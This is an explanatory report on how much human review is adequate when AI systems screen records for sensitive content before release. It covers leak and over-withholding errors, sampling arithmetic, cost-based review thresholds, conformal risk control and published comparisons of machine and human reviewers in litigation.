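# How much human checking is adequate when AI systems screen sensitive content before release

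## What is screened before release and what human checking can mean

Screening means deciding, before an organisation releases documents or data, which items or passages it must withhold. Release means making material available outside the group that holds it, whether to the public, to an opponent in a lawsuit or to researchers at another institution. Agencies, courts, law firms, hospitals and research bodies have traditionally relied on trained readers to screen material. Many now give part of this work to AI systems and must decide how much of the systems' output people should check.

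Suppose a government agency must publish a million documents, and a model has marked the names, addresses and paragraphs to black out in all of them. One person rereading everything at two minutes a document would need about 33,000 hours, or roughly twenty years of full-time work. The agency could hire a large team to reread everything, have a small team read only what the model marked, or publish at once and wait for complaints.

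Sensitive content is either confidential (classified, personal or legally privileged) or hazardous, meaning it could be used to cause serious harm. In declassification, officials decide which secret records the public may now read, and the US State Department already uses a model for this on its old diplomatic cables. Freedom-of-information laws require public bodies to open their non-exempt records, on request or by transfer to an archive. *The FACTS of Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review* (McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, 2019) reports that at least ninety countries have such laws. In a lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant documents but may hold back privileged ones, chiefly confidential exchanges with its lawyers. Courts in many countries remove the names of children, victims or private parties from judgments before publishing them, and hospitals remove names, dates and addresses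 from medical notes before outside researchers may use them. Journals and funders also have to decide what to withhold from research with dangerous uses, such as a laboratory protocol for making a virus spread more easily.

All of them are under pressure to use machines because of the volume of material. US agencies received about 14% more Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests in fiscal 2025 than in the year before, according to the Justice Department. In an assessment that the federal FOIA ombudsman published in September 2026, one in five agencies reported using AI or machine learning to process requests, the news site FOIA Advisor notes. Officials at the National Archives, the ombudsman's parent body, have warned that the technology should not replace human decisions about exemptions, according to the government technology outlet MeriTalk.

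### Leaks and over-withholding

A screener can make two kinds of error. A leak is a sensitive item or passage that goes out by mistake. Over-withholding is holding back material that the organisation could safely have released.

The United States Park Police made both errors in one set of records. A non-profit publisher that reports on prisons had asked for documents about legal claims the police had paid to settle. The police blacked out the names of four officers and failed to fully black out the names of two claimants. Judge Pillard (2025), in *Human Rights Defense Center v. United States Park Police*, wrote for a federal appeals court that the agency had given only generic reasons for hiding the officers. The court sent the case back with instructions to disclose the officers' names.

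The two errors harm different people. The leak harmed the claimants; in other settings, a leak can harm a patient, an informant, a client or, with hazardous material, strangers who never appear in the document. Over-withholding harms the requester and everyone who might have learned something from the records, and most of them never find out. An organisation that cannot screen at all ends up withholding far too much. Colavizza, Blanke and colleagues (2021) point out in *Archives and AI* that organisations unable to identify sensitive information can find it virtually impossible to grant freedom-of-information requests or open an archive to researchers.

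A leak is usually permanent. The recipient can easily copy a file and pass it on, and nobody can recall copies they cannot locate. The law helps only in part. The Park Police had obtained an order that barred the publisher from using the two claimants' names, but the appeals court struck it down because FOIA has no provision for taking back what an agency released by mistake, and courts have no inherent power to supply one. In civil lawsuits, however, a federal rule of procedure requires a party to return, sequester or destroy privileged material that its opponent handed over by accident.

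Judges do not all agree with that reading of FOIA. In 2022 another federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, had upheld an order to return or destroy records released by mistake, and Pillard left open how the law treats classified records. In July 2025 a trial judge in Washington let the federal firearms bureau take back 115 pages it had sent out without redactions, which listed people whose gun purchases it had monitored. The judge distinguished the case from the Park Police ruling "with some difficulty", according to the American Society of Access Professionals (2026), an association for people who handle records requests. At the appeal hearing, the judges seemed sceptical that they could reverse the order, according to Courthouse News Service's *Gunowners rip ATF clawback order for unredacted document*. Even where such an order stands, it does little about copies that have already reached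 people the agency cannot identify.

### Measuring the errors

Four ratios describe how well a screener works. Suppose that a machine sorts 1,000 documents, of which 50 are sensitive, with this result:

| | Sensitive | Not sensitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for withholding | 45 | 45 | 90 |
| Cleared for release | 5 | 905 | 910 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all documents that are sensitive, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Recall is the share of sensitive documents that the screener flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are sensitive, here 45 of 90, or 50%. The elusion rate is the share of cleared documents that are sensitive, here 5 of 910, or about 0.5%. If the agency follows the screener without checking, it releases five sensitive documents and withholds 45 that are not sensitive.

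An elusion rate of half a percent looks reassuring mainly because sensitive documents are rare. A machine that flagged nothing would miss every sensitive document and still have an elusion rate of only 5%, equal to the prevalence. With a million documents in the same proportions, the five leaks would become 5,000.

A screener that flags more documents will usually find more of the sensitive ones but also flag more harmless ones, so higher recall tends to come with lower precision. *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* gives an example from real legal work.

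In that 2019 paper, a list of search terms for finding privileged documents had a recall of 94.74% and a precision of 20.39%. It flagged almost 2.5 million documents, about two million of which were not privileged, and missed some 28,000 that were.

All four ratios assume that every document has a correct label, an assumption that Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, call a "convenient fiction". They expect an expert who labels a whole collection for relevance to score about 65% on both recall and precision when measured against a second expert's labels. Sensitivity is at least as hard to label correctly, because it depends on the context in which people wrote and used a document as well as on its subject, and it changes with time. McDonald and colleagues give the example of old official remarks that became delicate once Britain was negotiating its exit from the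 European Union. The ratios also depend on whether the agency counts documents or names. An email with nine names blacked out and a tenth left readable is a leaked document under the first method and one miss in ten under the second.

### Arrangements of human checking

In the most thorough arrangement, two people read every document without seeing each other's decisions, and a third settles disagreements. This can catch both kinds of error, including those caused by one reader's lapses of attention. Grossman and Cormack estimate that a majority vote of three experts might reach about 75% recall and 75% precision, where a single expert reaches 65%. The gain is modest because a document that misleads one reader often misleads the next, and extra readers do not help when they all lack the same context.

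In full review, a person looks at every item, regardless of how the machine classified it. McDonald and colleagues describe a version in which a model classifies documents in batches and a reviewer then reads each one, recording whether it is sensitive, which passages are affected and why. The model learns from those answers before the next batch. Because a person opens every document, full review can in principle catch both leaks and over-withholding, but in practice it catches only the errors that reviewers notice. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, cite two studies in which human reviewers had an average recall of 59.3% and 50.3%. Those reviewers were looking for documents relevant to a lawsuit, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well people find secrets. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's decision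 without enough scrutiny, can weaken full review further, because a reviewer who expects the machine to be right may skim the documents it cleared.

Review by exception takes much less staff time because a person looks only at items that the machine flags or classifies with low confidence. In the example of 1,000 documents, people would read the 90 flagged ones and could release many of the 45 harmless documents among them, which would reduce over-withholding. But nobody would read the 910 cleared documents, so the five sensitive ones among them would be released however careful the readers were.

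The readers can even add leaks by clearing sensitive documents that the machine flagged. Grossman and Cormack expect a competent reviewer to recognise at most about 70% of the relevant documents they read, and they multiply the recall of successive stages. If the machine catches 90% of the sensitive documents and the reader recognises 70% of those, overall recall falls to 63%, and leaks rise from five to eighteen or nineteen. This calculation assumes readers judge flagged documents like any others. A reader who knows about the flag will probably hesitate to overrule it, which keeps leaks down but leaves more harmless material blacked out.

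Sending people the uncertain cases as well recovers some of the machine's misses. A model commonly gives each document a score, and the agency sets a confidence threshold, the score beyond which the machine's decision stands unless a sample check overturns it. If the agency releases documents that score below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 without sending them to reviewers, the reviewers will see a sensitive document that scores 0.3, but not one that scores 0.02 because its only clue is a nickname the model could not connect with a protected witness.

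A sample check covers part of that gap. A person reviews a random sample of the machine's decisions to estimate its error rate. Sampling the cleared items estimates the elusion rate, and sampling the withheld items shows how often the machine withholds material it should have cleared. The sample must be large enough given how common sensitive content is in the collection. Even a good sample check removes only the errors in the sample, so it protects people only if the organisation responds to a bad result by screening again before release.

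The choice of which documents to sample also matters. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines elusion over documents that nobody has reviewed, and a sample of those gives no information about documents that human readers wrongly rejected. Douglas Forrest, who works for a litigation-services firm and advises plaintiffs, shows how large the difference can be in ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*. In his invented case of five million documents, a sample of only the unread ones suggests a recall of 76%, but adding samples of what readers had accepted and rejected lowers the estimate to 37%. He also cites a real case from a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, where sampling the documents the software had discarded gave a recall of 100% and a blind expert check of the whole collection gave 64%. The remedy is to sample people's decisions too.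 The law firm Sidley describes a patent suit over a neck-worn fan in which the plaintiff had to sample both the documents its own reviewers had rejected and those that no search term had matched.

The least demanding arrangement is to release material first and correct it only after complaints. This works better against over-withholding than against leaks. A requester can see a black bar and challenge it, as the prison publisher did, although that took a lawsuit and more than five years. People complain about a leak only if they notice it, and by then copies already exist. If the leak is a dangerous laboratory protocol, the reader who notices it may intend to use it rather than report it.

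### Three meanings of "adequate"

In one sense, checking is adequate if it keeps leaks within a stated limit, such as 1,000 in a million documents. This standard suits cases where someone can say how much harm is tolerable. It also needs a limit on over-withholding, since an agency could otherwise meet it by publishing nothing.

Another test is whether the error rate is no higher than the human baseline, meaning the error rate of people doing the same screening without the machine. To apply this test, an organisation has to measure both its people and its software against the same independent judgement. Grossman and Cormack complain that vendors and commentators in litigation ask for validation of the software but, as they always have, exempt manual review.

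Adequate can also mean that the organisation has met a legal duty of care. A court may consider its conduct and reasons as much as its error rates. ACEDS reports that in litigation over insulin prices, a judge refused to let a defendant validate its software by sampling only the unread documents. She found that the defendant had not shown that this method was reasonable, but made no finding that the software had missed too much.

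The same system can pass one of these tests and fail another. At the rates in the table, a million documents contain 50,000 sensitive ones, and the machine leaks 5,000 of them. That exceeds a limit of 1,000 but is far fewer than the 15,000 that unaided readers with a recall of 70% would leak. Whether the system satisfies a legal duty may depend on whether the agency tested the cleared documents before publishing them.

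When sensitive documents are rarer, the answers can reverse. If only 200 of the million documents are sensitive and the machine misses half of them, it leaks 100, well within the limit, while the same readers would have leaked 60. If one of the 100 leaked documents names a protected witness, and the agency skipped a check that its own rules required, the low total would probably not help the agency much in court.

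## The arithmetic of how many items people must check

The size of the collection, the prevalence of sensitive documents and the screener's recall determine how many leaks to expect.

*expected leaks = documents × prevalence × (1 − recall)*

If 2% of a million documents are sensitive, the collection holds 20,000 sensitive documents. A machine with 95% recall flags 19,000 of them. If its precision is 40%, it flags 47,500 documents altogether, 28,500 of them harmless. It clears the other 952,500, including the 1,000 sensitive documents it missed. If the agency releases everything the machine cleared, it leaks those 1,000 documents, which are about 0.1% of the release (the elusion rate).

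Small changes in recall greatly affect the number of leaks. Raising recall from 95% to 99% would cut them from 1,000 to 200. If precision fell to 20% while recall stayed at 95%, the machine would flag 95,000 documents, and the agency would have more to read or would withhold more harmless material, but it would still leak 1,000 documents because the number of leaks doesn't depend on precision.

It is easy to forget that the number of sensitive items a review misses depends on prevalence, the share of items that are sensitive. *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, by Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, opens with a lawsuit involving 50,000 documents, in which manual review finds 99% of the privileged ones and a machine finds 80%. The paper puts the misses at about 500 and 10,000, but those figures are right only if all 50,000 documents are privileged. If one in ten is, the misses are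 50 and 1,000, so manual review prevents 950 more leaks than the machine. Manual review costs $250,000 in the example, or about $263 for each of those leaks, ten times what the paper's figures imply.

Reading only the flagged documents cannot show how many leaks there are, or even put a limit on the number. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this by comparing two collections with identical flagged documents, one where every cleared document is harmless and one where every cleared document is sensitive. Someone who reads only the flagged documents cannot tell the two collections apart.

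### What a random sample can establish

Suppose a person reads n cleared documents, chosen at random, and finds nothing sensitive. If the elusion rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when p reaches 3/n. The person can therefore say with 95% confidence that the elusion rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who might conclude that an operation carried no risk because they had seen no complications from it.

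For a clean sample of 3,000 documents, the limit is 0.1%. Applied to 952,500 cleared documents, that still allows about 950 leaks.

In the example, with 1,000 leaks among the cleared documents, a sample of 3,000 would contain about three on average and would have only about a 4% chance of containing none. If it contains exactly three, the best estimate is about 950 leaks among all the cleared documents, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 200 to 2,800. If people have confirmed the 19,000 correct flags, the corresponding interval for recall is 87% to 99%. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, argues for reporting such an interval because a single figure may be too high or too low by chance.

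Stronger assurances need much larger samples. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a formula for the clean sample that rules out m or more misses among N cleared documents, which at 95% confidence is N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m)). Applied to the million-document example, it gives these figures:

| To rule out this many leaks or more | Clean sample needed | Share of cleared documents | Hours at one minute each |
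|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,850 | 0.3% | 47 |
| 100 | 28,100 | 3% | 470 |
| 10 | 246,600 | 26% | 4,110 |
| 1 | 904,900 | 95% | 15,080 |

Cleverer sampling cannot avoid most of this work. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove a lower limit on the reading required, which holds even if the auditor chooses each document based on what the earlier ones contained. To rule out ten or more leaks with 95% confidence, and nearly always pass a collection that has none, an auditor must read an average of roughly 90,000 cleared documents.

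Litigators have often settled for much smaller samples. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. Two percent of 952,500 is 19,050 documents, nearly as many as all the sensitive ones in the collection. Taken at face value, that margin would allow for recall anywhere from 50% to 100%. The rule of three gives a tighter limit of about 1,190 leaks if the sample of 2,399 contains no sensitive documents. Grossman and Cormack complain that vendors and commentators have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately samples can measure recall, and that quoting a margin of error encourages the mistake.

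All these limits depend on how the agency draws the sample. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, warns that pages from one bank statement, or invoices from one supplier's template, are not independent. An agency may learn much less from 3,000 pages drawn from 100 case files than from 3,000 pages drawn from 3,000 files. The agency must also fix the machine's settings before anyone looks at the sample. If it adjusts them after seeing the sample, it needs a new sample to test the result. It also cannot keep drawing samples until one contains no leaks. With 1,000 leaks present, each sample has only a 4% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of twenty samples passes is 58%.

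### What a second look removes

People checking the sample of 3,000 would find about three leaks, and about 997 would remain after the agency withheld those. To remove the rest, people have to read the documents that contain them.

Suppose the agency has people read all 952,500 cleared documents, and they catch 80% of the sensitive ones the machine missed. They find 800 and leave 200. Together, the machine and the readers miss 5% × 20%, or 1%, of all sensitive documents.

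The second figure in that multiplication must be the reader's miss rate on the documents the machine missed, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show for any sequence of detectors. Many of those documents are likely to be hard for people too, for example because a scan is blurred or a nickname makes sense only to someone who has read another file. If the reader catches only 40% of them, 600 leaks remain. Automation bias may lower the catch rate further.

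A reader's overall recall reveals little of this. A reader who finds 80% of 20,000 sensitive documents finds 16,000, but those could be 15,600 of the 19,000 that the machine also flagged and only 400 of the 1,000 it missed. The reader would then have caught 82% of the first group and 40% of the second, and only the 40% affects how many of the machine's leaks remain.

Measuring how often readers catch sensitive documents that the machine has wrongly cleared takes a lot of reading. About one cleared document in 950 is a miss, so finding 100 misses by random sampling would require reading about 95,000 documents, with readers better than those being tested. The agency could instead plant documents that an earlier human review found sensitive and the machine now clears. That test would probably overstate the readers' catch rate, because a person has already recognised those documents as sensitive.

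Sample checks need a correction for the same reason. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari divide the limit from a sample by the lowest catch rate the checker can be relied on to have. For the clean sample of 3,000, the limit of 950 leaks rises to about 1,190 if the checker recognises 80% of sensitive documents, and to about 2,380 if the checker recognises 40%.

Human readers can also wrongly release documents that the machine flagged correctly. If they release 1% of the 19,000 correctly flagged documents, that adds 190 leaks. An error rate of 5% adds 950, almost as many as the machine missed.

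### Hours and haste

Reviewing all of the million documents at one minute each takes 16,667 hours, or about ten years of work for one person. The flagged documents take only 792 of those hours. The other 15,875 are spent reading cleared documents, where a reader finds a sensitive one about once every 16 hours, or two working days.

Halving the review time to thirty seconds per item saves 8,333 hours. If reviewers still catch 80% of the machine's misses, this causes no extra leaks. If their catch rate falls to 60%, the number of leaks doubles from 200 to 400, or one extra leak for about every 42 hours saved. Only experiments with real reviewers can show how far the catch rate falls under time pressure.

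The agency could save about as much time by reading a random half of the cleared documents at the original pace. That would catch 40% of the misses and leave 600 leaks, so reading everything faster is better as long as the readers keep more than half of their original catch rate. But choosing the half at random ignores the machine's scores, which give some idea of where its misses are.

### When a check is worth its cost

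For a document that the agency would otherwise release, let p be the probability that it is sensitive, H the harm of leaking it, k the chance that a checker would catch it, and c the cost of the check. Releasing the document unread has an expected cost of p × H. Checking it costs c and leaves an expected harm of p × (1 − k) × H, because the checker may miss it too. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

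*p × H × k > c*

The simplest form of the rule assumes that the checker makes no mistakes. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to faulty answers from a system and sends an answer for review when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss from a fault. If the chance of a fault is 30%, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss, but not when it costs 40%. Lonkar allows for reviewers' mistakes and concludes that no single threshold suits every kind of item, because the consequences of an error, the cost of review and the skill of reviewers all vary. Review may never be worthwhile if reviewers are inaccurate enough or expensive enough.

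Oard and colleagues offer plausible costs for a lawsuit. Reading a document for privilege costs $5. If leaking one privileged document carries a 2% chance of forcing a $100,000 settlement, the expected harm is $2,000. In the million-document example, with a checker who catches 80% of sensitive documents, reading an average cleared document prevents about $1.68 of harm, less than the $5 it costs. Reading all the cleared documents would cost $4.8 million and prevent $1.6 million of harm. If a leak did $100,000 of harm on average, perhaps because the documents exposed informants, each check would prevent $84 of harm and the agency should read all of them.

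But cleared documents are not all equally likely to be sensitive. Suppose 100,000 have borderline scores and contain 800 of the machine's misses, while the other 852,500 have low scores and contain 200. If each leak does $2,000 of harm, reading a borderline document prevents $12.80 of harm on average, more than the $5 it costs. Reading a low-scoring one prevents less than 40 cents of harm. If the agency reads only the borderline documents, at the full minute each, it spends 1,667 hours and leaves 360 leaks. Hurrying through the whole cleared collection took almost five times as long and left 400 leaks.

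The cost rule also gives the score below which the agency should release documents unread. This threshold is the cost of a check divided by k × H, so it halves if the harm doubles. Here it is $5 ÷ $1,600, or about 0.3%, and a person should read any document with a higher probability of being sensitive.

At the top of the scale, the agency would withhold a document unless someone intervened, so a check is useful when it leads to the release of a harmless document. Suppose wrongly withholding a document does $50 of harm and the checker releases 80% of the harmless documents they see. A $5 check is then worthwhile until the probability that the document is sensitive reaches 87.5%. If the checker also wrongly releases 1% of the sensitive documents, each doing $2,000 of harm, that limit drops to about 58%, so even a small risk of mistaken release makes it sensible to withhold many flagged documents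 without checking them.

A person decides on items that fall between the two thresholds. Computer scientists call this a reject option, and the standard version is a rule that Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains the rule by assuming that both kinds of error cost the same and defining c as the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. The machine decides alone when the probability is below c or above 1 − c, and people review everything in between. With c at 0.2, people see the items between 20% and 80%. The range is much less symmetrical in the example because a leak costs forty times as much as a wrongly withheld document. The cost of a check can also vary, since a forty-page report takes longer to read than a short email. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a form of Chow's rule with a separate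 review cost for each item.

Wrongly withholding a document can cost more than leaking one. Oard and colleagues imagine a case with 500 privileged documents in which a court may strip protection from all 500 if more than twenty other documents are wrongly withheld. Spreading the same $100,000 settlement over those twenty mistakes makes each one cost $5,000, more than twice the expected cost of a leak. They also work out when lawyers should read everything or nothing instead of a selection. Under one set of assumptions, lawyers should read everything if $125,000 is at stake and there are 10,000 privileged documents, and nothing if $3,000 is at stake and there are 5,000.

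*Jointly Minimizing the Expected Costs of Review for Responsiveness and Privilege* (Oard, Sebastiani and Vinjumur, 2018) turns the rule into a working procedure. A machine first estimates how likely each document is to be relevant to the lawsuit and how likely it is to be privileged. The procedure then selects documents for junior lawyers to check for relevance and for more expensive senior lawyers to check for privilege, to minimise the combined cost of review and errors. In a simulation, its total costs were substantially lower than those of the alternatives. The researchers had no real privileged documents to test it on, so they used categories from a standard text collection as stand-ins.

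Such a procedure needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 90% of the documents given a probability of 0.9 are sensitive. Many classifiers' raw scores are not calibrated. Oard and colleagues suggest reviewing a few documents at each level of confidence and using the error rates to convert scores into probabilities. A few documents are not enough at the lowest probabilities, because confirming that a group is below the 0.3% threshold would take about 1,000 documents with no sensitive one among them. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only if the exact probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice.

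Cautious estimates can also mislead. If a sample of 300 cleared documents contains no sensitive ones, the upper limit on the elusion rate is 1%. An agency that used 1% in the cost rule would value each check at $16 and read the entire collection, but at the true rate of 0.1% each check is worth $1.68. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using upper limits as estimates and recommends stating the full range of uncertainty, taking into account what the agency already knew. Oard and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with different assumptions, then perhaps reading a little further down the list than the result indicates, in case of surprises.

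Some agencies cannot add staff or hours. They can rank documents by p × H × k per minute of reading and work down the list until time runs out. Their staffing then determines where they stop, and they should still estimate how many leaks remain in the documents they did not reach.

### Sampling by stratum and by batch

In stratified sampling, the agency divides the cleared documents into groups, or strata, by score, type or date, and samples each one separately. This lets it sample more heavily where it expects misses. To get an upper limit on the total number of leaks, it calculates an upper limit for each stratum and adds them up. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the result is valid even if the agency guessed wrongly about where the misses were, as long as it knows the size of each stratum and samples at random within it.

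A wrong guess leaves the agency with a weak limit on leaks. If it uses 2,700 of its 3,000 checks on the borderline documents and 300 on the low-scoring ones, finding no leaks in those 300 still leaves room for about 10,400 among the 852,500 low-scoring documents. (The calculation applies 97.5% confidence to each group so that both limits hold together at 95%.) Documents on a new topic are likely to end up in this thinly sampled group, because a machine that has never seen the topic may give them low scores.

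Acceptance sampling comes from factory quality control. An inspector takes a random sample from each batch, accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects, and otherwise rejects it or inspects it in full. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that a clean-sample audit of cleared documents is the strictest version of acceptance sampling, in which no defects are permitted.

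Suppose the agency releases its cleared documents in 100 batches of 9,525, reads 300 from each, and reads the rest of the batch if any of the 300 is sensitive. If the 1,000 leaks are spread evenly, every batch contains ten, and about 73% of batches pass with all ten still in them. Even with perfect readers, the agency reads around 280,000 documents to remove about 270 leaks, which is no better than reading the same number of documents chosen at random. But if all the leaks are in ten batches, it finds about 96% of them by reading fewer than 120,000 documents.

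A single grave document in a batch of 9,525 has only a 3% chance of being in the sample, so batch sampling is useful mainly when errors come in clusters, for example because one office used an unusual form that the machine could not parse. The agency has to draw the sample at random from the batch it is about to release, since last month's clean batches are little evidence about a batch on a new subject.

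### Setting the threshold by conformal risk control

The sampling plans test a machine after its threshold has been chosen. Conformal risk control is a method for choosing the threshold, using documents with known labels, so that the expected error stays below a target.

To limit the share of sensitive documents it leaks to 5%, the agency might collect 1,000 documents that experts have judged sensitive. For each possible threshold, it counts how many of them the machine would clear, adds one, and divides by 1,001. It then picks the threshold that flags the fewest documents while keeping the result at or below 5%, which means the machine can clear at most 49 of the 1,000. The added one is a safety margin for the next, unseen document. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives the general formula. If the collection contains 20,000 sensitive documents, the expected number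 of leaks is at most 1,000.

A stricter target requires more labelled documents. For a miss rate of 0.1%, or 20 expected leaks, the agency needs at least 999 known sensitive documents and a threshold at which the machine misses none of them. If 2% of documents are sensitive, the agency would have to label about 50,000 randomly chosen documents to find that many, which takes more than 800 hours.

According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), the method controls only the expected loss, and it requires the labelled and new documents to be exchangeable, or alike enough that shuffling them together would not change the statistics. The guarantee is an average over many possible sets of labelled documents, so an unlucky set could leave the true miss rate at 6%, or 1,200 leaks.

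The method also assumes that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows that without this assumption the error can exceed the target by any amount, up to the largest possible loss. The assumption holds if the agency withholds everything the machine flags. It may fail if people review the flags, because a more cautious threshold gives them more harmless documents to read, and tired reviewers may release sensitive ones they would have caught in a smaller pile.

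New topics break exchangeability. Suppose one in ten sensitive documents concerns a programme that started after the experts labelled their documents, and the machine finds only half of these. It then misses 1,000 sensitive documents about the new programme and 900 others, so leaks rise from 1,000 to 1,900. A fresh sample of 3,000 cleared documents would contain about six sensitive ones instead of the three the agency expected. Even if the leak rate had not changed, about one sample in ten would contain six or more, so the agency could easily overlook the change.

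Rare, grave items are a problem because they barely affect the overall miss rate. If ten of the 20,000 sensitive documents name protected witnesses, the machine could miss all ten and raise its overall miss rate by only 0.05 percentage points. Lonkar proves that a high average score can always hide such a failure and proposes a separate error limit for each critical category. But to show that a category's miss rate is below 0.1%, an agency must test about 2,995 independent items from it without a miss. If it tests only ten and the machine catches them all, the true miss rate could still be 26%.

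The cost rule also becomes hard to apply. If leaking one such document did a billion dollars of harm and readers caught 80% of what the machine missed, a $5 check would be worthwhile for any document with more than a one in 160 million chance of being one. No sample can measure a probability that small, so the agency would have to read everything, and its readers would still let through two of the ten on average.

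## Tests of machine and human reviewers on the same documents

Estimating leaks requires separate recall figures for the machine and for the people who might do its work or check it. Researchers give both the same documents and score them against one set of correct labels, the answer key. Most of the early tests come from lawsuits, where reviewers look for documents relevant to a dispute. If they miss one, the other side never sees it, whereas missing a sensitive document during screening causes a leak.

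### Searching and reviewing for lawsuits

In 1985, David Blair and M. E. Maron published a test of skilled paralegals searching a database of legal documents. The paralegals were told to find at least 75% of the relevant documents for each of 51 information requests. They wrote keyword searches, printed and read the results, and kept going until they believed they had reached the target. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reports that the paralegals found an average of 20% of the relevant documents.

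About 79% of the documents the paralegals retrieved were relevant, so they had no sign that the searches were failing. Blair and Maron argued that the paralegals could not have found much more even if they had known how much was missing. Gerard Salton, another researcher in the field, thought they could have found more by using broader searches or the system's relevance ranking and accepting more irrelevant results. Either way, the test measured keyword searching, since nobody read the documents that the searches missed.

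Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot (2010) studied people who read every document. They used documents from a Justice Department investigation of the Verizon-MCI merger. Lawyers had already decided once which of these to hand over. Two teams of professional reviewers independently read the same random sample of 5,000 documents and disagreed on 1,487 of them.

That amounts to 70% agreement, but most of it was on documents that both teams considered irrelevant. Of the documents that at least one team marked as relevant, both teams marked only 28%, a figure researchers call overlap. Each team's overlap with the original lawyers was only about 16%.

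Oot, who was also a senior litigator at Verizon, then ruled on the disputed documents. Measured against his rulings, the two teams had recall of 77% and 84%, and precision between 55% and 61%. When the same work was measured against the original lawyers' decisions, recall dropped to 49% and 53%, and precision to less than 20%.

Two companies also classified the documents with software. One of them had seen Oot's rulings, so the researchers could compare the software with the human teams only on the original decisions. Measured against those decisions, the two companies' software had about the same recall as the teams (46% and 53% for the software) and somewhat higher precision (27% and 30%). Grossman and Cormack call the comparison inconclusive because the software's advantage in precision was about ten percentage points, while the human teams' precision changed by about forty points depending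 on whether it was measured against the original decisions or Oot's rulings.

Grossman and Cormack's own study used results from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual event at which research groups test search methods on shared data. Eleven teams searched 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron for documents that matched requests lawyers had written for an imaginary lawsuit. Grossman and Cormack chose the two teams they thought most likely to show that machine assistance could improve on manual review. These were H5, a legal search company, and the University of Waterloo, whose entry Cormack had helped to run.

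H5 sampled documents and wrote large numbers of narrow search queries. Waterloo trained a classifier on its readers' decisions, used it to choose what they read next, and submitted only documents that a person had read. On average, people read 1.9% of the collection for each request. Waterloo's readers spent about 30 hours per request, whereas reading the whole collection at one minute per document would take almost 14,000 hours.

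For the manual review, law students or lawyers from document-review companies read a sample of about 7,000 documents per request. Grossman and Cormack used the results to estimate how well these reviewers would have done on the whole collection. The competing teams could appeal any of the reviewers' labels. A senior lawyer ruled on the appeals, and the corrected labels became the answer key.

| Subject of the request | Manual reviewers | Recall, assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, assisted | Precision, manual |
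|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prepay" transactions | Law students | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
| An accounting standard | Law students | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | Professionals | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Destruction of documents | Professionals | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
| Football and gambling | Professionals | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
| Average | | 77% | 59% | 85% | 32% |

The large difference in precision is statistically significant, but the difference in average recall is not, and it comes entirely from two of the five requests. If the same pattern held in sensitivity screening, the assisted method would withhold much less harmless material, but the evidence that it would also leak less is weak.

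The students could have very low precision and still be right about most of what they read. The figures imply that about 2,500 documents in the collection were relevant to the first request and that the students would have wrongly marked about 4% of the rest, or about 36,000 documents, as relevant.

Grossman and Cormack also examined 211 relevant documents that the professional reviewers had missed on two of the requests. They judged 65% of the misses to be plain mistakes, such as rejecting an email about a morning of shredding when the request was about destroying documents. Another 31% went against the senior lawyer's written guidance, under which even an automatic warning about a full mailbox counted as relevant. They considered only 4% open to reasonable disagreement. They classified the misses themselves, and one of them had a stake in the result.

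### Objections to the TREC comparison

*Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) lists several objections that critics have raised. The manual reviewers may have been poorly trained and supervised, or may have understood relevance differently from the senior lawyer. The competing teams may have applied unusual skill and effort. The appeals may also have favoured those teams, because the teams chose which labels to challenge and the lawyer did not rule blind.

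The objection to the appeals is serious. A successful appeal turned a manual reviewer's decision into an error and often a team's decision into a correct answer, and no one appealed on the reviewers' behalf. This could have considerably widened the gap between the teams and the reviewers, though it would not explain misses as obvious as the shredding email. Grossman and Cormack point to biases that favored the reviewers. The teams overlooked some of the reviewers' errors, which then counted as correct, and the reviewers had more detailed guidance than the teams.

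The study also did not test a machine working alone, because people read thousands of documents in every winning entry. Keeling (2020) disputed the usual reading of both this study and the Verizon one, and argued from new research that manual review is better "where it counts". Grossman and Cormack (2021) replied that the new research lacked statistical tests and compared a classifier alone with a classifier followed by human readers. Both arrangements use a classifier, so the exchange did not settle how a machine alone compares with people who read everything.

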